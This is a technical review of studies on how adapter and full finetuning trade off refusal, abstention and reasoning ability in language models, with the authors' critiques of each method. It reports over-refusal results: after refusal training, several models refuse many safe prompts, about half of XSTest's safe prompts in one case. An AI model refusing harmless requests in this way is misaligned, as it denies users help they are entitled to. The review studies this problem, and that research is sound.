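Full finetuning made all three models much safer but less accurate. LoRA made them about as safe as full finetuning did, with accuracy close to that of the original reasoning models. Accuracy fell slightly for the 14B model on programming and for the 8B model on AIME, and rose for the 7B model. BeaverTails showed the same pattern as StrongREJECT.

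This comparison used the same data for both methods, and the result held on every model and benchmark. It does not show that low rank was the reason, because both methods also used the same learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵. If that rate suited LoRA, it was probably about ten times too high for full finetuning, based on the ratio Thinking Machines found, and that alone could have caused forgetting. Testing every epoch shows the effect of stopping full finetuning early, but not of taking smaller steps. A full finetuning run at 5 × 10⁻⁶ would take little compute and would show how much of the advantage comes from the adapter.

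### How small can the adapter be?

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then varied the adapter on the 14B model and compared the configurations by their Pareto frontiers. A saved copy of the model is on the frontier if no other copy from the same configuration is both safer and more accurate.

Rank 1 gave the best frontier on AIME and was at or near the best on GPQA, so higher ranks brought no benefit. This fits the idea that refusal is a low-rank change. But AIME has only 30 questions, and choosing the best epochs by test score favours whichever configuration scored well by chance, so small differences between ranks mean little.

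Adding adapters to the attention matrices made almost no difference. The choice of matrix within the MLP mattered more. An MLP in these models multiplies its input by two matrices separately, the up projection and the gate projection. It applies a nonlinear function to the gate's output, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses a third matrix, the down projection, to return the result to the input's size. Adapters on the up projection alone did about as well as adapters on all three matrices, and better on the programming tests. Adapters on the gate or down projection alone did worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman have no explanation for this.

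Adapting only the up projections in layers 17–32 of the 48 layers worked as well as adapting the whole model on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on programming. Adapting them in layers 5–20 or layers 25–40 gave clearly worse trade-offs. Only layers 21–24 are in the middle range and neither of the others. Either those four layers are especially important, or the adapter also needs the layers on both sides of them.

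At rank 4, with adapters on both attention and the MLP, LoRA's weight updates overlapped slightly less with the original weights than full finetuning's did. Removing the part of the update that lay along the 64 strongest components of the original weights lowered safety, and scaling up the remainder restored it. The best version of this method beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA but did slightly worse on HumanEval+. The gains are too small and uneven to show that overlap with the original weights causes the loss of reasoning ability.

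### What the theory explains

Xue and Mirzasoleiman support their results with a mathematical model of finetuning in which the language model is a single matrix W that predicts an output vector from an input vector. W starts out perfect at a base task, which represents reasoning, and is then trained on a new task, which represents refusal. Each task has a target matrix and a subspace containing its useful inputs. The analysis assumes that the two subspaces are orthogonal and that every input also contains a little noise outside its own task's subspace. Both tasks are scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C on each.

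Because of the noise, inputs for the new task slightly activate the weights that serve the base task. Those weights only add error to the new task, so training gradually removes them. If full finetuning runs until the loss stops falling, it removes them entirely, and the loss on the base task is then at least C.

LoRA can make only r independent changes. If the new task needs r* of them, the best rank-r solution uses r* to learn the new task and spends the remaining r − r* on removing the strongest components of the base task. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call this surplus the overshoot. If the rank is at least r*, they prove that

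base-task loss ≤ C × overshoot / D,

plus a remainder that vanishes as the noise becomes small. D is the intrinsic dimension of the base task. It equals the sum of the squared singular values of the target matrix (the strengths of its independent components) divided by the largest squared singular value. Ten equally strong components give D = 10, and one dominant component gives a D close to 1.

For example, a rank-8 adapter trained on a task that needs only one direction has an overshoot of 7. Xue and Mirzasoleiman ran simulations at three values of D, for which the bound gives:

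| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | Bound on base-task loss at an overshoot of 7 |
|---|---|
| 118.5 | 0.06C |
| 15.5 | 0.45C |
| 1.2 | 5.8C |

The last bound is uninformative, because removing the whole base task would increase the loss by only about C. In the simulations, many ranks worked well for both tasks at D = 118.5, a narrow range worked at 15.5, and none worked at 1.2. A second result shows that the rank can also be too low to learn the new task. If that task has intrinsic dimension D′, its loss after training is at least C(1 − r/D′), so a rank-1 adapter on a task with D′ = 10 would leave a loss of at least 0.9C. In theory, LoRA is therefore best suited to cases where the ability to be preserved is spread over many directions and the new behaviour needs few.

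The paper's account of full finetuning depends on training for a very long time. Suppose the new task has a signal of size 1 and noise of size 0.01, and the step size is 0.25. By the paper's formula for gradient descent, each step halves the remaining error in the weights for the new task but shrinks the weights for the base task by only 0.005%. After 20 steps, the model has learned the new task almost perfectly and kept 99.9% of the base task. Losing half of the base-task weights would take about 14,000 steps. In this theory, full finetuning does well on both tasks if it stops early enough, so the theorem can't explain why a few epochs on a small dataset did so much damage in practice.

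Assuming that the tasks are orthogonal also removes much of the difficulty. Harmful and harmless requests often share words, subjects and methods, and a question about chemistry may call on both reasoning and refusal. With orthogonal inputs, there are no borderline requests, so there is no over-refusal. The theory leaves out nonlinear layers and interactions between adapters in different layers, and it cannot represent a model that can still solve a problem but declines to.

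### A model on which LoRA did not help

In a counterexample from the paper, Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They measured its usefulness on three language-understanding tests (COPA, MultiRC and CB) and its safety on StrongREJECT. LoRA did not give a good trade-off between usefulness and safety.

They explain this by intrinsic dimension. Following instructions is intuitively simpler than reasoning, so it may occupy fewer directions and be easier to damage. But they did not measure the intrinsic dimension of either ability, and the intuition could be wrong. Following instructions can involve summarising, translating, answering questions and writing code, which together may not need fewer directions than solving mathematics problems.

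The explanation also fits poorly with the paper's own bound. The adapters have rank 1 unless stated otherwise, and refusal must need at least one direction, so the overshoot is zero and the bound predicts almost no damage to the base task at any intrinsic dimension. If refusal needed more than one direction, the theory would predict that the adapter fails to learn refusal, again without harming other abilities. The combined surplus across the 1.5B model's many adapted matrices might do harm, but the theory covers only one matrix.

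Simpler explanations are possible. The model is much smaller than the other three, was trained differently, and was tested for usefulness in different ways. Training two models of the same size, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the reasoning model s1.1-7B, on the same refusals would separate the effect of reasoning training from that of size. Repeating this at several ranks would test the theory directly, because if the theory is right, the damage to the chat model should grow with rank and disappear at rank 1.

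### Over-refusal

Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not use an over-refusal benchmark, and they left jailbreaks out of scope. The LoRA models' accuracy on mathematics and programming questions shows that they weren't refusing everything. But those questions don't resemble harmful requests, so the results can't show whether the models would refuse harmless requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process.

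There is reason to expect the model to refuse safe prompts, because full finetuning on the same dataset caused this problem severely. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained s1.1-7B on DirectRefusal. The original model refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest, and the trained model refused about half. Training on just ten examples from DirectRefusal had nearly the same effect. With those ten examples, average safety across three tests of harmful requests rose from 38% to 89%, and the model refused 48% of the safe prompts.

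Ten examples can't have taught the model what is harmful, so it must already have had much of that knowledge. This supports the view that refusal is easy to switch on. Refusing selectively is harder, and the content of the data made a large difference to it. R1-ACT is a dataset of 959 examples in which the model first assesses whether a request is harmful and may conclude that it isn't. Training on all of R1-ACT led s1.1-7B to refuse 19% of the safe prompts, while training on only ten of its harmful examples led the model to refuse 56%. Unlike R1-ACT, DirectRefusal gives an adapter no examples of suspicious requests that deserve an answer. Until someone runs XSTest or OR-Bench on the rank-1 models, we won't know whether they became much less useful despite keeping their reasoning ability.

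### Refusals in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues think that the loss of reasoning ability comes mainly from the training text. Another model or a person usually writes the thoughts and refusals, so finetuning pulls the model away from its own way of writing as well as teaching it to refuse. Their method, DGR, has the model rewrite each thought and refusal in its own words before training. A filter restores the original text when a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the task. Training then proceeds as usual.

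The table shows the results of fully finetuning s1.1-7B on three datasets. Before this finetuning, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests, and 38.3% of its replies to harmful requests were safe.

| Dataset | Reasoning: original text | Reasoning: rewritten text | Safe replies: original text | Safe replies: rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
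| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered about three quarters of the lost reasoning performance on DirectRefusal and over half on R1-ACT, but only a fifth on STAR-1, leaving a drop of 9 to 16 points. On s1.1-32B, rewriting DirectRefusal raised the reasoning score from 47.0% to 60.1%, compared with 68.4% before training.

Huang, Hu and colleagues provide some independent support. They trained three models on SafeChain, whose reasoning traces came from a DeepSeek reasoning model. Their DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, while the other two lost seven and eight. It also became only slightly safer, with harmful replies falling from 51% to 42%.

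It is less clear whether familiar wording is what matters. Xie and colleagues show that models whose answers to mathematics problems stayed closer to the original model's answers were also more accurate. But a model that has stopped thinking before it answers will produce text unlike the original's and will also get more problems wrong, so the correlation doesn't identify the cause. Rewriting the DirectRefusal examples also replaces their single fixed sentence of thought with varied thoughts. A useful control would be refusals with equally long and varied thoughts written by a different model.

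Xie and colleagues also trained QLoRA adapters with rank 16 on attention and the MLP, one of the few tests of refusal training on a four-bit model. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, the model averaged 59.2% on reasoning, slightly above the untrained model, and 98.7% of its replies to harmful requests were safe, the best combination in the study. Full finetuning on the same data scored 48.7% on reasoning, but it used a learning rate five times the adapter's 10⁻⁵, so this comparison also doesn't isolate the adapter's effect.

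With the original DirectRefusal data and the same QLoRA settings, safety stayed at 38.3%, which Xie and colleagues take as evidence for rewriting. But the trained model's scores match the untrained model's to the decimal on all three safety tests that make up the average, on GSM8K, and on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. Such a match is very unlikely if the adapter changed the model much. The adapter may have barely learned anything, or there may have been an error in the evaluation. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's adapters learned to refuse from the same dataset at a higher learning rate, so an adapter does not need rewritten text to learn refusal.

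### Recovering refusals the model already has

Li, Si and colleagues use no refusal text. Their method, SafeReAct, is based on the assumption that reasoning training has masked the chat model's refusals without erasing them. To test this, they scored each weight by its absolute value times the size of the inputs it receives, once on reasoning problems and once on safety data. They then removed the weights that were in the top 40% for reasoning but not in the top 30% for safety. The pruned models gave far fewer harmful replies, while removing a random 20% of the weights made no difference. This is good evidence that reasoning training had not erased the safe behaviour, although a damaged model may also score as safe because it can no longer write a competent harmful answer.

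SafeReAct uses the pruned model as a target. It trains a rank-16 adapter on the original reasoning model for 300 steps with a loss of

α[(1 − t/2T) × alignment loss + (t/2T) × retention loss],

where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is a constant weight (not LoRA's α). The alignment loss measures how far the model's activations on harmful requests are from those of the pruned model, which sees the same requests with a reminder to be safe. The retention loss measures how far its activations on about 1,000 reasoning examples have moved from their original values. Training starts with alignment alone and ends with equal weight on both. The losses compare activations only at every fifth layer.

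The comparison method was ordinary finetuning, also with rank-16 LoRA, on SafeChain's 50,000 examples plus some reasoning problems. The table shows the share of harmful replies to JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and the accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Harmful replies: original | SafeChain, LoRA | SafeReAct | GSM8K: original | SafeChain, LoRA | SafeReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33% | 27% | 0% | 88% | 63% | 87% |
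| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45% | 8% | 1% | 92% | 71% | 91% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 23% | 7% | 0% | 94% | 81% | 94% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 43% | 9% | 0% | 93% | 79% | 91% |

The SafeChain columns count against the claim that LoRA alone is enough to preserve reasoning ability. The first three models are the ones Xue and Mirzasoleiman used, and here LoRA training on refusals lowered their GSM8K scores by 13 to 25 points. This training used a higher rank than theirs, adapters on attention as well, and a much larger dataset, and any of these differences could explain the drop.

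SafeReAct almost eliminated harmful replies and never lowered scores on GSM8K or MATH500 by more than two points. It also worked on a medical model, where harmful replies fell from 66% to 6% and accuracy on medical questions fell from 77% to 74%. The safety figures may be somewhat too favourable, because Li, Si and colleagues chose the pruning thresholds by results on JailbreakBench and used AdvBench, another of their tests, to build the safety data for pruning. On XSTest, which they used for neither step, harmful replies also fell, from 8–27% to 2–5%.

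On XSTest's safe prompts, which test for over-refusal, SafeReAct raised refusals by at most two percentage points in the four models tested, to 4% or less. The keyword count used to measure this may miss some refusals, because SafeReAct never trains on a particular wording. The result is still encouraging compared with the 50% that full finetuning on DirectRefusal produced.

No study has compared SafeReAct with rank-1 LoRA on DirectRefusal. SafeReAct has the advantage of training on about 1,000 reasoning examples, and adding these to DirectRefusal might protect reasoning just as well with a much simpler procedure. All of these results come from supervised methods or matching activations. *SAVeR²* uses supervised finetuning only as a warm-up, then applies reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check and training requests of moderate difficulty. Huang, Hu and colleagues caution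 that their findings may not extend to reinforcement learning.

For a developer with one GPU, a small adapter on the middle layers is a sensible first attempt because it takes little compute and the reported losses are slight. The more important change to the published recipe is probably to the training data. DirectRefusal only trains a model to refuse, so the training set should also include requests that look harmful but deserve an answer, and reasoning problems with their full working.

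## Does adapter training for other tasks weaken refusal and abstention?

Most adapters train a model for tasks other than refusing or abstaining, such as summarising conversations or answering in a particular style. The model usually already refuses and abstains to some degree, but adapter training on data with no examples of either can make it decline less often. Abstention fell in GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral after training on questions about scientific papers, and AbstentionBench found the same in models trained for step-by-step reasoning.

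### Why ordinary data can have this effect

A simplified calculation shows that training on answers should weaken refusal and abstention most when the model would otherwise have declined the prompts. Suppose a model either answers a prompt or declines it, with probability p of declining, and let s = log(p/(1 − p)) be the log-odds of declining. If the training example contains an answer, the loss is −log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to s is p. Each example therefore pushes the model towards answering in proportion to how likely it was to decline. The push is close to zero for a recipe request, which the model would have answered anyway, and close to its maximum for a question on which the model would have abstained.

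The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt can change how it responds to others. If training lowers s, the log-odds of refusal, by 3 for every prompt, a model that refused a harmful request 90% of the time before training will refuse it 31% of the time afterwards.

Everyday instructions should do little damage by this route, but they can also interfere with refusals indirectly. Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, assume that refusals depend on a low-rank part Wₛ of each weight matrix. Let X hold a layer's inputs on harmless training prompts, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the weight update is then GXᵀ, and

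Wₛ(GXᵀ)ᵀ = (WₛX)Gᵀ.

If harmless prompts partly activate Wₛ, then WₛX is nonzero and the product generally is too. Training on harmless prompts then disturbs the weights that refusals rely on. This argument shows that interference is likely, but not whether it makes the model refuse less or more. It applies equally to full finetuning because it doesn't depend on the rank of the update.

### Refusals after training on harmless data

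Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that finetuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the data were harmless. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) says researchers have seen this in both open and closed models, with LoRA as well as full finetuning. People can also use finetuning to remove refusals on purpose, but this section is about developers who don't intend to.

Li and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for one epoch on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They then tested the models on 30% of AdvBench's harmful prompts and used Llama-Guard-3-8B to judge the replies. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful replies before training, but 23.7% of its replies were harmful after training at rank 16 and 31.7% at rank 32. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share rose from 1.4% to 11.7% at rank 16 and 8.7% at rank 32. Doubling the rank increased harmful replies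 in one of the four models tested and reduced them in the other three, so using a lower rank did not reliably preserve refusal.

The training data may matter more than the rank, possibly because Alpaca teaches a model to carry out requests in free text, as it would when complying with a harmful request. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on commonsense questions, 6% to 9% of its replies to harmful prompts were harmful at ranks 16, 32 and 64.

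Ao and colleagues got a similar result for Llama-2-7B-Chat after five epochs of training on Alpaca at rank 8, with adapters only on attention. They counted 25.2% of the trained model's replies to harmful prompts as harmful. Their test counts any reply without a refusal keyword as harmful, and the keywords include "OpenAI" and "Hello!". Before training, the model scored 5.2% in one experiment and 15.5% in another, so it is unclear how much of the 25.2% came from training.

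Li and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of the original Llama-2-7B-Chat to recognise harmful prompts paired with safe replies. On the LoRA-finetuned model, these probes were more than ten percentage points less accurate. They conclude that the adapter altered the features that trigger refusals. However, the old probes could also fail because the activations have moved, even if the model still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. Training new probes on the finetuned model would show whether it still makes this distinction.

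### Models taught new facts stop admitting ignorance

Abstention can almost disappear when a model is finetuned on new facts. In *SEAT* (first released as *Don't Make It Up*), Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one of three datasets. PISTOL has 400 questions about 20 invented contracts, and TOFU has 4,000 questions about 200 invented authors. The third dataset covers news from January to June 2025, after both models' training data end.

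The main test used 187 questions about made-up things, such as the lifespan of a mythical creature from "RYFUNOP". Shen and colleagues had checked that both models could admit ignorance on such questions before finetuning. They recruited 20 people to judge the replies, and counted a reply as an abstention only if it clearly admitted ignorance and referred to the content of the question. The table shows the share of replies that met this standard.

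| Training method | Llama 3: PISTOL | TOFU | News | Qwen2.5: PISTOL | TOFU | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0% | 12.7% | 0% | 4.7% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| R-Tuning | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0% | 5.2% | 18.9% | 6.8% |
| Replay of abstention examples | 80.6% | 48.7% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 73.3% | 78.0% |
| SEAT | 95.4% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 100% | 99.4% | 100% |

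All five methods taught the new facts almost perfectly. But when asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025, Llama 3 replied "Ringo Starr's" after LoRA training on the invented contracts. The original model had said that it was not aware of any such announcement. (The answer is Pope Francis.)

The simplified calculation helps to explain why the models lost so much of their abstention. They would originally have abstained on most of the training questions, so each example strongly trained them to answer instead. A question about an invented contract also closely resembles a question about anything else absent from a model's training data. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effect of teaching new facts, but an adapter trained on ordinary instructions might reduce abstention much less.

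Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to drift in the model's activations. In the original Llama 3, questions about familiar facts and questions about invented subjects formed separate groups in the final layer. After full finetuning on PISTOL, the activations for TOFU questions, which the model had not seen, mixed with those for familiar facts. LoRA also reduced the separation. To support this account, they prove that the change in the average abstention score is at most

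L × ‖W_U‖ × (average distance that the final activations move),

where W_U is the matrix that turns activations into scores for each token, and L limits how fast the abstention score can change with those token scores. A model whose activations on unknown questions barely move must therefore keep most of its abstention. The converse doesn't hold, because activations can move a long way in directions that have nothing to do with abstaining. The bound shows that limiting drift is sufficient, but not that drift is harmful in itself.

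Their remedy, also called SEAT, has two parts:

- It freezes a random 80% of the model's weights and trains the rest.
- For each training example, it makes a copy with a random invented name in place of the subject, and penalises the finetuned model for responding differently from the original model on that copy.

SEAT's penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For Llama 3 trained on PISTOL, freezing weights alone preserved abstention on 80.6% of the test questions. Full finetuning with the penalty preserved it on 63.0%, and combining the two preserved it on 95.4%. SEAT trains about 1.6 billion weights in an eight-billion-parameter model, far more than a rank-8 adapter, so training fewer parameters is not enough to preserve abstention.

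SEAT did not cause obvious over-abstention. The trained models still correctly answered 99.1% of questions about well-known facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. For Llama 3 trained on PISTOL, MMLU rose from 63.8% to 64.0%, while GSM8K fell from 76.3% to 74.3%.

These results may overstate how well SEAT works on real questions. The original model tends to abstain when it sees an invented name, so the penalty in effect trains on the model's own abstentions. The 187 test questions also concern invented names. Shen and colleagues obtained similar results, between 91% and 96%, when they trained on PISTOL and tested on TOFU or the reverse, but both datasets are invented too. Questions about obscure real people would be a harder test, because the names alone wouldn't reveal that the model lacks the answer.

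Shen and colleagues did not try the penalty with LoRA, but the two would be easy to combine. Switching off the adapter gives the original model's response without a second copy of the weights.

### Tracing abstention to individual training examples

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a few bad examples cause a model to answer too readily, in which case a developer could remove them. They finetuned four models, with one to seven billion parameters, on the same 64,000 examples from the Tülu 3 collection, which teaches a model to follow instructions. They mention no adapters, so the results concern finetuning in general.

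To find the examples that affect abstention, they used influence functions. Let f be the average log-probability that the model gives to abstentions on 300 unanswerable questions. Giving training example z slightly more weight moves the model's weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(z), where L(z) is the loss on that example and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The predicted effect on abstention is then

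I(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A positive score means giving the example more weight should make the model abstain more. One example with a negative score had a prompt about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know" and a reply that confidently compared them.

Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, and retrained the models after changing one group at a time. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing the replies with abstentions worked much better. The table shows the results of doing this to the 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, which make up 2.5% of the training data. Recall has the same meaning as in AbstentionBench, and the last two columns show how often the model correctly chose whether to answer or abstain.

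| Model | Recall: original data | Random replies rewritten | Lowest-scoring replies rewritten | Right choice: original data | Lowest-scoring replies rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 49.0% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 63.2% | 69.1% | 68.5% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 49.3% | 66.8% | 68.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 63.3% | 70.1% | 70.0% |

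Choosing the right examples clearly strengthened the effect of the rewriting, but the models mostly abstained more often without becoming much more accurate about when to abstain. In OLMo2-7B, recall rose by 16 percentage points while the share of correct choices stayed at 70%, so mistaken abstentions must have cancelled out the gain. The published figures imply that over-abstention rose from roughly 11% to 25%. The extra abstentions were at least concentrated on the kinds of question Luo and colleagues had targeted, those with unknown answers or false premises.

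Rewriting had little effect on other abilities. In OLMo2-1B, GSM8K accuracy fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, compared with 35.5% after rewriting random examples. The scores from OLMo2-1B were also useful for choosing examples for the other three models, so a developer may be able to use a small model to choose examples for a larger one.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals on OLMo2-7B. Rewriting the highest-scoring examples as refusals raised the safety score on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, from 84.1% to 85.9%, but lowered the XSTest score from 51.6% to 25.2%. They interpret the fall on XSTest as over-refusal. That explanation is doubtful, because the score also fell to 25.2% when they rewrote the same examples to encourage compliance. On WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, the score rose from 64.4% to 76.4% after training on refusals.

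### Protecting refusals when training an adapter

SafeReAct is designed to recover refusals that reasoning training has masked. Other methods are meant to prevent an adapter from damaging refusals, or to repair the adapter before use.

SaLoRA intervenes during training. The developer first runs about 300 harmful prompts and their refusals through the model, and finds the 32 directions that account for most of each adapted matrix's output. If the columns of U are these directions, the matrix

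C = I − UUᵀ

removes anything that lies along them. SaLoRA places this fixed matrix after the adapter, so the layer adds CBAx to its usual output instead of BAx. Training can then change the output only in the remaining directions. After training, the developer multiplies C into B, so the extra matrix doesn't slow the model down.

This restriction makes the new task harder to learn. SaLoRA therefore initialises A and B from the parts of the original weights most relevant to the task, and subtracts their initial contribution from W so that the model starts out unchanged. Without this initialisation, models trained with SaLoRA learned commonsense reasoning less well than those trained with ordinary LoRA. One reason may be that U comes only from harmful prompts, with no comparison to harmless ones, so some of its 32 directions may be important for all text.

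*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) modifies an adapter after training. It subtracts the pretrained model's weights from those of its chat version and uses the difference to define a safety-aligned subspace. It then projects the adapter's update onto this subspace in selected layers. This requires no further training, but the developer needs the weights of both models. The subspace also reflects everything else that chat training changed, including style and helpfulness.

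The table shows the share of harmful replies that Li and colleagues measured after training on Alpaca at rank 16. They also tried adding a safety reminder to the LoRA-trained model's prompt.

| Model | Before training | LoRA | LoRA with safety reminder | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 11.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 7.8% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
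| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 47.8% | 82.5% | 79.6% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA kept harmful replies close to their original level in the three Llama models and below it in Mistral. The comparison somewhat favours SaLoRA, because the prompts used to build C and the test prompts both came from AdvBench. Adding a reminder to the prompt, the easiest of these methods to try, reduced harmful replies more than Safe LoRA did on the two Llama 2 models.

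SaLoRA did not lower task accuracy relative to LoRA. After training on commonsense questions at rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% on eight tests with SaLoRA and 59.2% with LoRA. Its rate of harmful replies was 0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. More than half of the accuracy gain came from one test, HellaSwag, where LoRA scored only 32.6%. Preparing C and the initial adapter took about seven minutes, and training took three hours.

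SPLoRA, the method of Ao and colleagues, removes parts of the finished adapter. Like Safe LoRA, it starts from the difference M between the chat and pretrained weights. It computes the projection

P = M(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

and measures the distance between each layer's update ΔW and its projection PΔW. It then deletes the update in the ten layers where this distance is greatest, which returns those layers to their original weights.

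As written, this formula gives every layer a distance of zero if M is square and has full rank, because P is then the identity matrix and PΔW equals ΔW. The attention matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, so the method can distinguish between layers only if M lacks full rank or the software uses an approximation. Ao and colleagues also rescale the distances with a new metric, E-DIEM, but this doesn't change which ten layers have the greatest distances if the scaling constants are the same for every layer, as the formulas suggest. SPLoRA may then mostly be removing the largest updates, so a useful control would be to delete the ten largest without any projection.

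Ao and colleagues report that, for Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on Alpaca, harmful replies fell from 25.2% with LoRA to 7.4% with Safe LoRA and 4.6% with SPLoRA. Scores for overlap with the reference answers were almost the same, at 24.6, 24.2 and 25.0. But they also report an average harmfulness score of 0.79 for SPLoRA on a scale that starts at 1, so at least one figure in that comparison is wrong.

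They also trained three Llama chat models and one Gemma model, with one to eight billion parameters, on conversation summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. SPLoRA reduced the share of harmful replies from 23–70% to 6–26%, depending on the model, and its summaries were about as good as LoRA's or slightly better. When 20 of the adapter's layers were removed instead of ten, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave slightly more harmful replies and wrote worse summaries. A later method, *S3LoRA* (2025), also prunes adapters without extra data, but it looks for layers in which the update is unusually concentrated.

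SAGE keeps the model's weights frozen and edits its activations as it runs. It estimates a refusal subspace, then learns small additive and multiplicative edits for the new task, restricted to directions orthogonal to that subspace. Gates control when the edits apply. *Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing for Safer Localized LLM Adaptation* reports tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with small amounts of training data from ARC and BoolQ, two question-answering datasets. Models adapted with SAGE had competitive task accuracy and consistently complied with fewer harmful requests from StrongREJECT, AdvBench and JailbreakBench than models adapted with standard PEFT. *Safe Downstream Adaptation of LLMs via Refusal-Orthogonal Gated Editing* also reports competitive accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

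Keeping edits orthogonal to a refusal subspace doesn't guarantee that the model will still refuse harmful requests. Some research has found separate directions for recognising harm and for refusing, so an edit could leave the refusal direction unchanged but weaken the model's recognition of harm. Later layers would then be less likely to produce a refusal. SaLoRA has a similar limitation, because a permitted change in one layer alters the inputs to all later layers.

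### Over-refusal, abstention and the choice of LoRA

The experiments on SaLoRA and SPLoRA measured harmful replies and task performance, but not over-refusal. Mistral gave fewer harmful replies after SaLoRA training than the original model did, so it may also have started refusing more harmless requests. Running XSTest before and after training would show whether it had.

Ao and colleagues come closest to testing abstention. They score how accuracy improves as a program withholds the model's most uncertain answers. After training on Alpaca, the score was 70.6 for LoRA, 67.2 for Safe LoRA and 71.6 for SPLoRA. However, the score is based on an outside estimate of confidence, so a model could score well without ever saying that it doesn't know.

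Protecting refusal might also partly protect abstention, because the two share some directions in the network. But Joad and colleagues found that models still declined many incomplete or unanswerable requests after the direction for harmful ones was removed, so a safeguard built only from harmful prompts probably leaves part of what abstention depends on unprotected. Shen and colleagues' 187 questions would be a simple first test for a model trained with SaLoRA or SAGE.

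Their results also give the most direct comparison of LoRA with full finetuning. LoRA kept slightly more abstention in four of the six cases, but never more than 15.2%. Both methods used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA and should have made its changes smaller. Li and colleagues and Ao and colleagues found substantial losses of refusal with LoRA but ran no matching full finetuning, so their experiments can't show which method weakens refusal more.

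An adapter has the practical advantage that an operator can switch it off. A program could send each prompt to the base model first and use the adapter only if the base model doesn't refuse. This would keep the original refusals, including any mistaken ones, but would require some extra computation. It would work less well for abstention when the adapter teaches new facts, because the base model would abstain on questions that the adapter had learned to answer.
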